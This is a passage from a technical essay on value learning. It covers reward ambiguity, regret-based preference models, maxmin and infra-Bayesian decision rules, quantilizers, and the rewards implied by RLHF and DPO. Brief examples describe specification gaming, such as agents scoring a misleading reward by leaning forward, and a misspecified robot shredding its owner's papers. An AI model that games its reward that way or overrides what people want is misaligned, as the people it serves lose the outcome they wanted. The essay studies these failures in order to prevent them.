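Other mistakes can be serious however small they are. If the learner has a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong probabilities for the outcomes of actions, nothing guarantees that the error will be below 0.5, a level Skalse and Abate describe as very large. Suppose the owner steers the robot to the study as a demonstration. Her discount factor is 0.8, but the learner assumes 0.9 and so treats the plain and shaped rewards as equally good explanations. With her actual discount factor, the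 shaped rewards make staying at the dock worth −10 and going to the study worth −13. A learner that chose the shaped rewards would conclude that she wanted the robot to stay at the dock. Larger potentials would produce the same reversal with a much smaller difference in discount factors than the 0.1 here.

Skalse and Abate also proved that for a wide class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred utility function. For example, someone who slightly prefers a clear desk might clear it on 50.1% of days. If the learner estimates 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference.

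These worst-case results prove that badly misleading cases exist but not that they are common, and an error about someone who barely cares may do her little harm. Skalse and Abate note that designers might avoid some of these cases by ruling out certain rewards in advance, as long as they don't rule out the true one. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of people led to large errors and better models reduced those errors.

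The learner also needs a model of what people believe has happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting a person's feedback as a response to the behaviour she thinks she saw. In their theory, she values what happened by adding up its features, such as a clear desk or papers kept safe, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Her feedback depends on the features she believes are present. Suppose that whenever she sees a clear desk, she believes the papers are safe too. Her ratings then reveal only the combined value of the two features. If that total is 10, the learner could assign all 10 to the clear desk, and a robot using those values would still expect a score of 10 after throwing the papers away. The learner can tell the two values apart if her beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate the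 features.

### Judging by reward or by regret

Comparisons require a model of people too. Most work on RLHF in which people compare stretches of behaviour assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each stretch falls short of optimal behaviour. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a stretch $\sigma$ is

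$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\textstyle\sum_\sigma r + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from a given state onwards. Both models feed the difference between two stretches into the same formula as Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a van is four steps from its destination, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But the van in the first clip took the best possible steps, so its regret is 0. The van in the second clip now needs six more steps, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

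If people judge by regret but the learner models them as judging by total reward, it has to find rewards that explain this 98%. It might assign 0 to a step towards the destination and −2 to a step away. These are the original rewards after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential and no discounting. A robot that maximised them would still drive to the destination, but someone reading them would wrongly conclude that driving in the right direction carries no penalty.

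The learner could also make a worse mistake by inferring rewards of 2 for a step towards the destination and 0 for a step away. These rewards would explain the comparisons just as well because, as Knox and colleagues point out, a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out when the clips are equally long. But with these rewards, the van could get more reward by driving back and forth forever than by arriving.

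To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The instructions described the rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary steps cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

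The researchers tested each model on comparisons they had not used to fit it. Guessing 50% every time gives an average loss of 0.69. The total-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the subject's actual answer. The regret model therefore predicted answers slightly better. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, subjects still tended to prefer clips that ended in a better position relative to where they began, which total reward alone cannot explain.

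The researchers also used each model to learn rewards from the comparisons, then checked how well a van that maximised those rewards would do in the game. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set had about 18 to 90 comparisons, but both models always did so with about 180 or more. The study covers a single game, and the subjects had been taught its rewards. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good play, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

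### Reading and editing a reward table

Suppose the robot's owner opens its settings and finds the shaped rewards for the trip to the study. She sees −29 for entering the hall, decides nothing is wrong with the hall, and changes the number to 0. The robot now gets 28 each time it returns from the hall to the dock, and loses nothing by going back into the hall. Repeating this forever is worth about 147 from the hall, compared with 20 for entering the study, so the robot never enters the study. If the settings had shown the plain rewards, she would have had no reason to change anything.

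A reward table should therefore come with the decision rule that the robot will use with it, including the discount factor and the probabilities it assumes. The owner also needs to know how the learner interpreted her feedback, because a 0 for driving in the right direction could mean that the step carries no penalty or that it is the best possible step. The numbers also have different meanings under decision rules that plan for the worst case or deliberately stop short of maximizing reward.

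Designers could also replace a confusing table with an equivalent one that is easier to read, but the two may be equivalent only under some conditions. In the room without a carpet, a display could correctly summarise the robot's values as "carrying tea: 5". This is simpler than listing 0 for a safe arrival and 50 for a spill, and it predicts the same behaviour there. But if the robot still acts on the longer list, the summary leaves out the 50 for a spill, the one number from which the owner could have foreseen the problem with the carpet.

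## What worst-case decision rules do to utility numbers

When a value learner plans for the worst case, the utility function that makes it behave well may differ from the one that describes what people want. Someone who checks the utilities against her own judgement could therefore reject utilities that would make the learner behave well, or approve ones that would make it behave badly.

### Maxmin expected utility

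Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave the worst-case rule its standard form in economics. The agent has a utility function $u$ and a credal set $K$, and it values an option $f$ at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it:

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in K} E_P[u(f)]$$

If the set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

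Suppose a value learner has to choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 100 if people want its result and 0 if they don't. Plan B is worth 45 either way. Based on the evidence, the probability that people want A's result is between 0.3 and 0.8. A learner that follows maximin uses the lowest probability, so it values A at 0.3 × 100 = 30 and picks B. A learner that maximises expected utility has to use a single probability. If it uses the midpoint, 0.55, it values A at 55 and picks A.

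Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximin formula if they satisfy a few conditions, most of which resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's. One new condition weakens independence, so that mixing two options with the same third option has to preserve their order only if the third offers the same prospects whatever the world is like.

Another condition, uncertainty aversion, has no counterpart in von Neumann and Morgenstern's list. It requires an agent that likes two options equally to like a mixture of them at least as much as either, because a mixture can be a hedge. Suppose plan C is worth 100 if people do *not* want A's result and 0 if they do. Its lowest expected value is 20, when the chance that people want A's result is 0.8. Flipping a fair coin between A and C has an expected value of 50 whatever that chance is, so a maximin agent prefers the coin flip to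 A, B and C. An expected-utility agent never strictly prefers the coin flip to both plans, because the flip's expected value is the average of theirs.

### Repairing a choice by changing a number

Suppose people would choose plan A because they consider 0.55 a reasonable guess. Designers who want a maximin learner to choose A too might raise the 100 in its table. The new number must be above 150, because 0.3 times that number has to exceed 45. With 160, the learner values A at 48 and picks it. But a reviewer who sees 160 and knows that people rate the result at 100 will naturally change the entry back to 100, and the learner will return to plan B.

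If nobody corrects the 160, it causes errors in other decisions. For example, the learner might be offered a gamble with the same two outcomes and a *known* 0.35 chance of the good one. People value this gamble at 35 and prefer plan B, but the learner values it at 0.35 × 160 = 56 and takes it.

No single table makes a maximin learner with this credal set agree with people on both choices, even if we change the other entries. Let $x$ be the utility of a wanted result, $y$ that of an unwanted one and $z$ that of plan B. If $x$ is greater than $y$, the learner picks A only when $0.3x + 0.7y > z$ and refuses the gamble only when $0.35x + 0.65y < z$. These conditions can't both hold, because $0.35x + 0.65y$ is larger than $0.3x + 0.7y$. The same happens if $y$ is greater than $x$, where the worst chance for A becomes 0.8.

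Nor is maximin the only rule for unknown odds. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst expected values, and Savage's minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. The original table leads to different choices under different rules:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.55 | 55 | 45 | A |
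| Maximin | 30 | 45 | B |
| Hurwicz's rule with equal weights | 55 | 45 | A |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 15 | 35 | A |

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses are complete probability distributions over everything it might observe. It can compute only with fairly simple ones, but the real world contains other agents and the agent itself. Kosoy told AXRP host Daniel Filan that a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is simple. Because this is false, there is no general guarantee that the agent's predictions will improve with experience.

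An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. In Kosoy's example of an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. It consists of all the distributions with that property and makes no prediction about the odd-numbered bits, which might follow a pattern that no computer could calculate. A Bayesian agent could average over these distributions, but it would get a single distribution with definite odds for every odd-numbered bit. The infra-Bayesian agent instead learns that the even bits are 0, uses this, and plans for the worst case on the odd bits. Similarly, a hypothesis about a robot's owner could be that she wants her papers kept safe, leaving all her other wishes open.

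The agent gains a lower bound on how well it will do. Murphy, the imagined opponent, need not exist. Diffractor and Vanessa note in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent with no real adversary will do better than its guaranteed value.

### Why the theory adds a constant

A credal set is enough for an agent that makes one plan at the start and sticks to it. An agent that revises its beliefs needs more, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a game. Someone flips a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. COPY gives 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 whatever the agent says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, REVERSE HEADS gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

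Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves the question of what to say on heads:

| Plan for heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent that plans in advance and cannot randomise should say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent simply updates each distribution, "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a minimum reward of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan. The update discarded the reward that the agent could have expected if the coin had landed tails, which was higher in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS.

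Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution $\mu$ in the set. The scale $\lambda$ records how likely the distribution made the observations so far, and the constant $b$ records the expected reward from everything that did not happen. The agent's value for a reward function $f$ becomes

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)} \left( \lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b \right)$$

After heads, $\lambda$ is 0.5 for both environments, while $b$ is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth the smaller of 1 and 0.25, and saying "tails" is worth the smaller of 0.5 and 0.75, as in the table.

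Economists had already studied how such agents should revise their beliefs. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991) defines several rules, including a maximum-likelihood rule that keeps only the distributions that made the observation most likely. This rule doesn't help in the coin game because heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so the tie remains.

The constants make the agent consistent, but they are hard for people to interpret. A reviewer who inspects the agent after the coin has landed heads finds a bonus of 0.5 attached to COPY and 0.25 attached to REVERSE HEADS. Both bonuses come from the case where the coin lands tails, which didn't happen. If she deletes them as irrelevant, the tie between "heads" and "tails" returns.

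### An infinite reward that nobody receives

Newcomb's problem produces an even stranger number. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices accurately, lets an agent take either the first of two boxes or both. The first box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The second box always contains $1,000. Agents that take only the first box therefore leave with $1,000,000, while agents that take both leave with $1,000.

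Reinforcement-learning hypotheses describe what happens after an action. They have no direct way to express that Omega foresaw the action. Kosoy explained to Filan how infra-Bayesianism gets around this. The agent treats Omega's prediction as Murphy's choice, and the designers add a fictional rule that proving Omega wrong brings infinite reward, which they call Nirvana:

| Omega's prediction | Take one box | Take both |
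|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Both boxes | Infinite | 1,000 |

A wrong prediction would give the agent an infinite reward, so the worst case is always a correct prediction. The agent takes one box because the minimum reward for doing so is 1,000,000, compared with 1,000 for taking both.

A careful reviewer would surely object to the infinities. The realistic payoffs for a wrong prediction are 1,001,000 if the agent takes both boxes after Omega predicted one, and 0 if it takes one after Omega predicted both. With these payoffs, the minimum for taking one box is 0 and the minimum for taking both is still 1,000, so the agent now takes both boxes even though every number in its table is correct.

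Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural form of the trick, in which the set of possible outcomes after a wrong prediction is empty. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the agent behaves the same way. A display could then show "impossible", which is much easier to understand than an infinite reward.

### A first working agent

For several years infra-Bayesianism had almost no working software. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof of concept. It handles bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the resulting reward. When they gave the agent a single probability distribution instead of a set of them, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

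In one experiment, arm 1 had a chance of paying out between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 had a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both chances every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed it an average of 0.4. It would do so even if arm 1 kept paying more, because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive, only to lower its payout as soon as the agent switched. A Bayesian agent needs a prior to choose, and some priors favour arm 1, but a uniform prior would also have led it to arm 2.

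In a second experiment, the agents could learn. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In safe worlds nothing else happened, but in risky worlds the first arm sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being safe. The table gives each agent's median regret, where regret is how far the agent fell short of the best policy for the actual world. The Bayesian agents in the table always picked the arm that currently looked best.

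| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The title's claim of outperformance therefore depends on the Bayesian agent being badly wrong about the danger. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. In safe worlds, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means it pulled that arm 99 times to avoid a nonexistent trap. A reviewer who saw only these choices would probably conclude that the agent's designers had assigned the wrong rewards to the arms.

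### Whether a worst-case learner would ask

Dearnaley, whose question about infra-Bayesianism and value learning began the exchange on readable utilities, also asked whether an infra-Bayesian learner would try to find out what people want. It might expect Murphy to choose the worst case whatever people answered, and so see no point in asking.

The worry is justified for plans A and B. Suppose the learner can ask people, with no loss of utility, whether the chance that they want A's result is between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.6 and 0.8. After the low answer, A guarantees only 30, so the learner picks B and gets 45. After the high answer, it picks A, which guarantees 60. Murphy chooses the low answer, so the guaranteed value is 45, the same as without asking. The learner therefore has no reason to ask, and it won't ask if doing so reduces utility at all.

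An expected-utility agent gains from asking the same question. If it considers the two answers equally likely and uses their midpoints, 0.4 and 0.7, it picks B after the low answer and A after the high one. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 70 = 57.5, compared with 55 if it doesn't ask.

The maximin result depends on three assumptions. First, Murphy must be free to choose the answer, with no minimum probability for the high one. If every distribution in the credal set gave the high answer a probability of at least 0.2, asking would raise the guaranteed value to 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48. Second, the learner must have no better option than B after the low answer. If plan C were available, it would guarantee 50 after that answer, so asking would be worth 5 to a learner that couldn't flip coins. Third, the learner must face the decision only once.

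The rule that Kosoy described to Filan avoids some of this pessimism. The agent takes the minimum within each hypothesis, then averages these minimums, weighted by its prior. Suppose "0.3 to 0.5" and "0.6 to 0.8" are separate hypotheses, each with a prior of one half. Without asking, both plans are worth 45, since A's value is the average of 30 and 60. With asking, the value is the average of 45 and 60, or 52.5. Asking therefore adds 7.5, more than it did for the expected-utility agent. Whether the learner asks depends on how its designers divided the uncertainty between the prior and the sets, which a table of utilities does not show.

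Recent theoretical work makes the learner find out which set it is facing. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a game of $T$ rounds in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary picks the true hypothesis once, and then picks a distribution from the relevant set in every round. The learner's regret is

$$R_T = T V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

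where $V^*$ is the most that an agent could guarantee itself per round if it knew the true hypothesis. In the example, $V^*$ is 45 under the low hypothesis and 60 under the high one. A learner that always picked plan B would lose up to 15 per round under the high hypothesis, so it has to try plan A sometimes.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for the special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm for them probably doesn't exist. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that are more limited still. In each situation, such a hypothesis gives only a lower bound on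 a combination of the reward and what follows, and only for one recommended action.

Kosoy and Pathak assume that the learner knows the reward function from the start. Their theorem is about learning how the world responds, so applying it to value learning would require treating what people want as part of each outcome. Their simplest algorithm also shows what someone might find when inspecting a learner partway through learning. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible and enlarges it only when the evidence requires. Until then, the guess leaves out some bad outcomes, so the learner's values for the arms are too high by design. Outcomes that the adversary never uses may never be added. Leaving them out doesn't increase the learner's regret, but a person would be wrong to conclude that they are impossible.

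### A penalised opponent

Maximin lets Murphy choose any distribution in the set, however unlikely it seems. A gentler rule starts from a best guess, $p$, and lets Murphy choose any distribution $q$, but penalises choices far from $p$. The penalty is a positive number $\theta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL(q \| p) = \sum q \log(q/p)$. Economists call the resulting preferences multiplier preferences. A higher $\theta$ weakens Murphy by increasing the penalty for any given departure from $p$.

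The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{-u/\theta}$ and rescale so that the total is 1, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. Substituting this choice gives an exact equality:

$$\min_q \left( E_q[u] + \theta\, KL(q \| p) \right) = -\theta \log E_p\!\left[e^{-u/\theta}\right]$$

The right-hand side contains no opponent and increases with the expected value of $-e^{-u/\theta}$, so the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility agent with utility $-e^{-u/\theta}$.

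With $\theta = 20$, the equally spaced utilities 0, 50 and 100 become −1, −0.082 and −0.007. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, they put the middle outcome at about 92. The same policy therefore fits a table with the middle outcome at 50 if the agent imagines an opponent, and a table with it at about 92 if the agent doesn't. In the second table, people seem hardly to care whether they get the middle outcome or the best one.

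The strength of the opponent can change which plan the agent picks. At a best guess of 0.55, plan A is worth about 16 when $\theta$ is 20, so the agent picks B. When $\theta$ is 200, A is worth about 49, so the agent picks A.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that choices can reveal whether an agent has a penalised opponent or a curved utility function if they include both bets on events with unknown odds and gambles with known odds. Bets with unknown odds are not enough on their own, because in this theory the opponent can tamper only with unknown odds. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the agent's best guess of its chance of winning is 0.5. With $\theta = 20$, an agent with a penalised opponent values a bet on an uncertain event at about 14 and a coin flip for the same prize at 50. An agent with the curved utility function values the two equally.

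For a value learner, this means that several utility functions fit the same behaviour. Designers can address the problem by including questions about known odds in the feedback, such as a choice between a coin flip and a bet on an unfamiliar tennis match.

### Choices that no single reward explains

The penalised opponent has an equivalent table, but plain maximin may not. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied which tasks a designer can specify with a single number for each step. They considered tasks with several objectives, tasks that require avoiding risk, and tasks that depend on what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. They found that most tasks in each group cannot be expressed with a single reward function of this kind.

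The coin flip between plans A and C shows why this applies to the worst case. The two candidate reward functions are "people want A's result" and "people do not want it". Under the first, A earns 100 and C earns 0, and under the second, A earns 0 and C earns 100. An agent that maximises the lower of its two expected rewards flips the coin, because each candidate then gives it 50. Under any single reward function, even one that takes the agent's whole history into account, the expected reward of the coin flip is the average of the rewards for A and C, so it cannot be higher than both.

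A single column of scores can't faithfully represent such an agent's values. A readable display would have to show each candidate utility function separately and state the rule that combines them.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The respondent's remark that utility numbers need not make sense to people was about one extension of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel try to remove the special role that most theories give to the agent. An ordinary agent's utility or reward function depends on its own observations and actions, whereas a physicalist agent's utility function depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, so it can cover things the agent never observes. The agent is itself a computation, so it can look for itself in the world as it would for anything else.

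The theory restricts utility functions with an odd rule called the monotonicity principle, which says that, other things being equal, a universe that runs more computations can never be worse than one that runs fewer. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green one. The universe may run neither experience, either one alone, or both. Monotonicity requires "neither" to be the worst case and "both" to be the best. Someone who likes the green room and hates the red one might assign 10 to green alone, −10 to red alone, and 0 to both "neither" and "both". These numbers break the rule, and changing the scale or zero point can't fix them, because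 they are in the wrong order.

People can easily imagine fates worse than death, so the principle seems to exclude ordinary human preferences. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe people, Kosoy replied that she did not know, but listed some possibilities. A year after publication, she called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. The restriction matters for value learning because PreDCA, an alignment method she proposed, depends on the theory.

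Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gave new definitions that remove the requirement. Under these definitions, a physicalist utility function can rank a bad experience below no experience. It would still assign values to computations, so a robot's owner who wanted to check "papers kept safe" would need someone to translate that phrase into facts about which programs the universe runs.

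### Showing the credal set with the utilities

A maximin agent's utilities still have meaning. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the utility function is unique up to scale and shift, and that the credal set is also unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. When the odds are known, every distribution in the set assigns the same probabilities, so maximin ranks options as expected utility does. Designers can therefore measure a person's utilities using gambles with known odds, as Ramsey and von Neumann did, and use the results unchanged in a maximin rule.

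On this view, the original utility of 100 for plan A was right, and the designers should have changed the credal set instead. If they narrow the range from 0.3–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, plan A's worst-case expected utility is 50 and the learner picks it. The learner also refuses the gamble with a known chance of 0.35, whose expected utility is only 35. Both choices are correct, and a reviewer finds the 100 she expects.

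A display could also mark the choices that depend on caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects maximin with a stricter standard that uses the same utility function and credal set. Under the stricter standard, one option ranks above another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. Neither plan A nor plan B ranks above the other, because A is better when the chance is above 0.45 and worse when it is below. The reviewer would know to check the range of chances if the learner reported "B, but only as a precaution", and to check the utilities if it reported that B was better under every distribution.

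I think a robot's owner could understand a range such as 0.3 to 0.8, but infra-Bayesian sets are rarely this simple.

The sets contain distributions over whole histories, each with its own scale and constant. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that two different sets can produce exactly the same behaviour, and that adding an environment to a set may have no detectable effect. Even the simple range has this problem. If the learner has only plans A and B, an owner who raises the upper end from 0.8 to 0.95 to encourage plan A will not change the learner's behaviour, and may not understand why.

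Aryal and colleagues keep their sets manageable by storing only the extreme points, since no other point can change the minimum. For a single unknown probability, that means storing two numbers. Their agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, and they regard larger problems as an open question.

The reply also depends on the learner getting its utilities from feedback about known odds. A learner that watches someone choose plan A and wrongly assumes she uses maximin with a range of 0.3 to 0.8 will infer that she values A's result at more than 150. Showing the credal set would help a reviewer notice the mistake, but it wouldn't correct the number.

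### The dispute about Murphy

Dearnaley accepts that an agent should be cautious when it doesn't know the odds, but he thinks Murphy is the wrong model of ignorance. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI value learner*, he argues that mistakes act like random interference, which pulls the world towards disorder. Disorder is usually bad, but rarely the worst possible outcome. A student who guesses on a test with five options per question will score about 20%, and to score 0% reliably she would have to know the right answers and avoid them.

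Dearnaley therefore proposes setting the utility of disorder to zero and having Murphy push outcomes towards zero from either side. If a plan's expected test score could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, maximin values the plan at 0%, while Dearnaley's rule values it at 20%. In a situation already worse than disorder, his rule favours some randomness, such as throwing grenades into a minefield, which may clear some of the mines. He expects such situations to be rare, because creating one usually takes a capable agent with opposing goals.

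His rule would bring a learner's caution closer to ordinary human caution, and perhaps make its numbers easier to recognise. It would also require designers to estimate how bad disorder is, and he admits their estimates may be inaccurate. Infra-Bayesians can answer that they use Murphy to establish a guaranteed minimum, not to make a forecast, and that the guarantee holds even if the world contains an adversary.

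A value learner with the wrong estimate of what people want is itself a capable agent whose goals differ from theirs, so it may create the kind of situation that Dearnaley considers rare. For example, a neglected desk ends up covered in scattered papers, which is roughly what disorder looks like. A robot that wrongly believes its owner wants an empty desk might shred every sheet, which she would find much worse than the mess.

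## Decision rules that hold back from the maximum

A robot that shreds its owner's papers because shredding scores highest might do less damage if it did not always choose the highest-scoring action. Several decision rules restrain an agent in this way. To predict what such an agent will do, a person has to read something besides its utility function, such as a list of ordinary actions, the strength of a penalty, or a target.

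### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser. For a chosen fraction $q$, it works as follows:

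1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, add up the actions' base probabilities until the total reaches $q$.
3. Drop everything below that point and divide the remaining probabilities by $q$, so that they add up to 1.
4. Pick an action at random using the new probabilities.

Suppose the base distribution describes what human cleaners do with a desk covered in papers, and the robot's utility function wrongly puts shredding first. With $q = 0.2$, the robot would act like this:

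| Action | Utility | Cleaners | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred the papers | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Stack the papers | 9 | 14% | 70% |
| Straighten them where they lie | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Leave the desk alone | 0 | 60% | 0% |

Shredding and stacking take up 15 of the top 20 percentage points, so only 5 of straightening's 25 points fit. A maximiser with the same utilities would shred the papers every time.

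Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this rule safer. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution $D$, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If each action does some harm $c(a)$ that the utility function leaves out, and this harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

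If shredding does 100 points of harm and the other actions do none, the cleaners cause an average of 1 point, the quantilizer 5 and a maximiser 100. The quantilizer's average is exactly the limit. That limit would be 10 times the cleaners' harm with $q = 0.1$ and 100 times with $q = 0.01$.

The owner can rely on this limit without reading the utility function, as long as she trusts the cleaners. But to predict what the robot will do, she needs the base distribution and the fraction as well as the utilities. Her corrections may also have no effect. If she lowers the utility of shredding from 10 to 7, shredding is still in the top fifth, and the robot still does it 5% of the time. She has to lower it below 6 to make the robot stop.

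MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limit applies to each choice separately. Suppose a disaster happens only if the robot takes a particular action three times in a row, and cleaners take that action 1% of the time. Cleaners would cause the disaster once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer that takes the action 5% of the time would cause it once in 8,000, which is 125 times as often. Applying the rule to whole plans would limit the increase to five times again, but there are usually far too many plans to rank.

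The limit on harm also assumes that the utility function's mistakes are mostly overestimates. Carey shows that the guarantee still holds if the function underestimates actions by no more than a fixed amount. Without that limit, the guarantee fails. Large unlisted benefits in ordinary actions could offset large unlisted harms in the actions that the quantilizer favours, so the cleaners' average would look fine even though the quantilizer's was terrible. In that case, copying the cleaners gives the best guarantee.

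Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one of them, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its reward for leaning forward. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, ranging from 380 recordings for a pinball game to 3,835 for the hopping robot. Agents trained to maximise the misleading reward scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them at that task in all three games. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better with the hopping robot than an agent that imitated all the recordings. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

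### Policies kept near a reference policy

When developers train a language model with RLHF, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the same model before this stage of training. Training then maximises

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best policy for this objective. For each answer $y$ to a prompt,

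$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt. Anyone who has both policies and $\beta$ can therefore work out the reward that the trained policy implies, up to a constant. Suppose a policy picks answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. The logarithm of its odds is log(90/10) = 2.20. To find how much better A's implied reward is, we subtract the logarithm of the reference policy's odds and multiply by $\beta$:

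| Reference policy (A/B) | $\beta$ | A's implied reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 80/20 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 95/5 | 1 | −0.75 |

The policy behaves identically in all four rows. The first two differ only in scale, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the penalty by the same positive number never changes the best policy. In the last row, the policy usually picks A, the answer with the *lower* reward, because the reference policy picked A even more often and training moved the policy only a short way towards B.

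Rafailov and colleagues used the implied reward to simplify training. In their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), they put it into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward model's score. The constant cancels, which leaves

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

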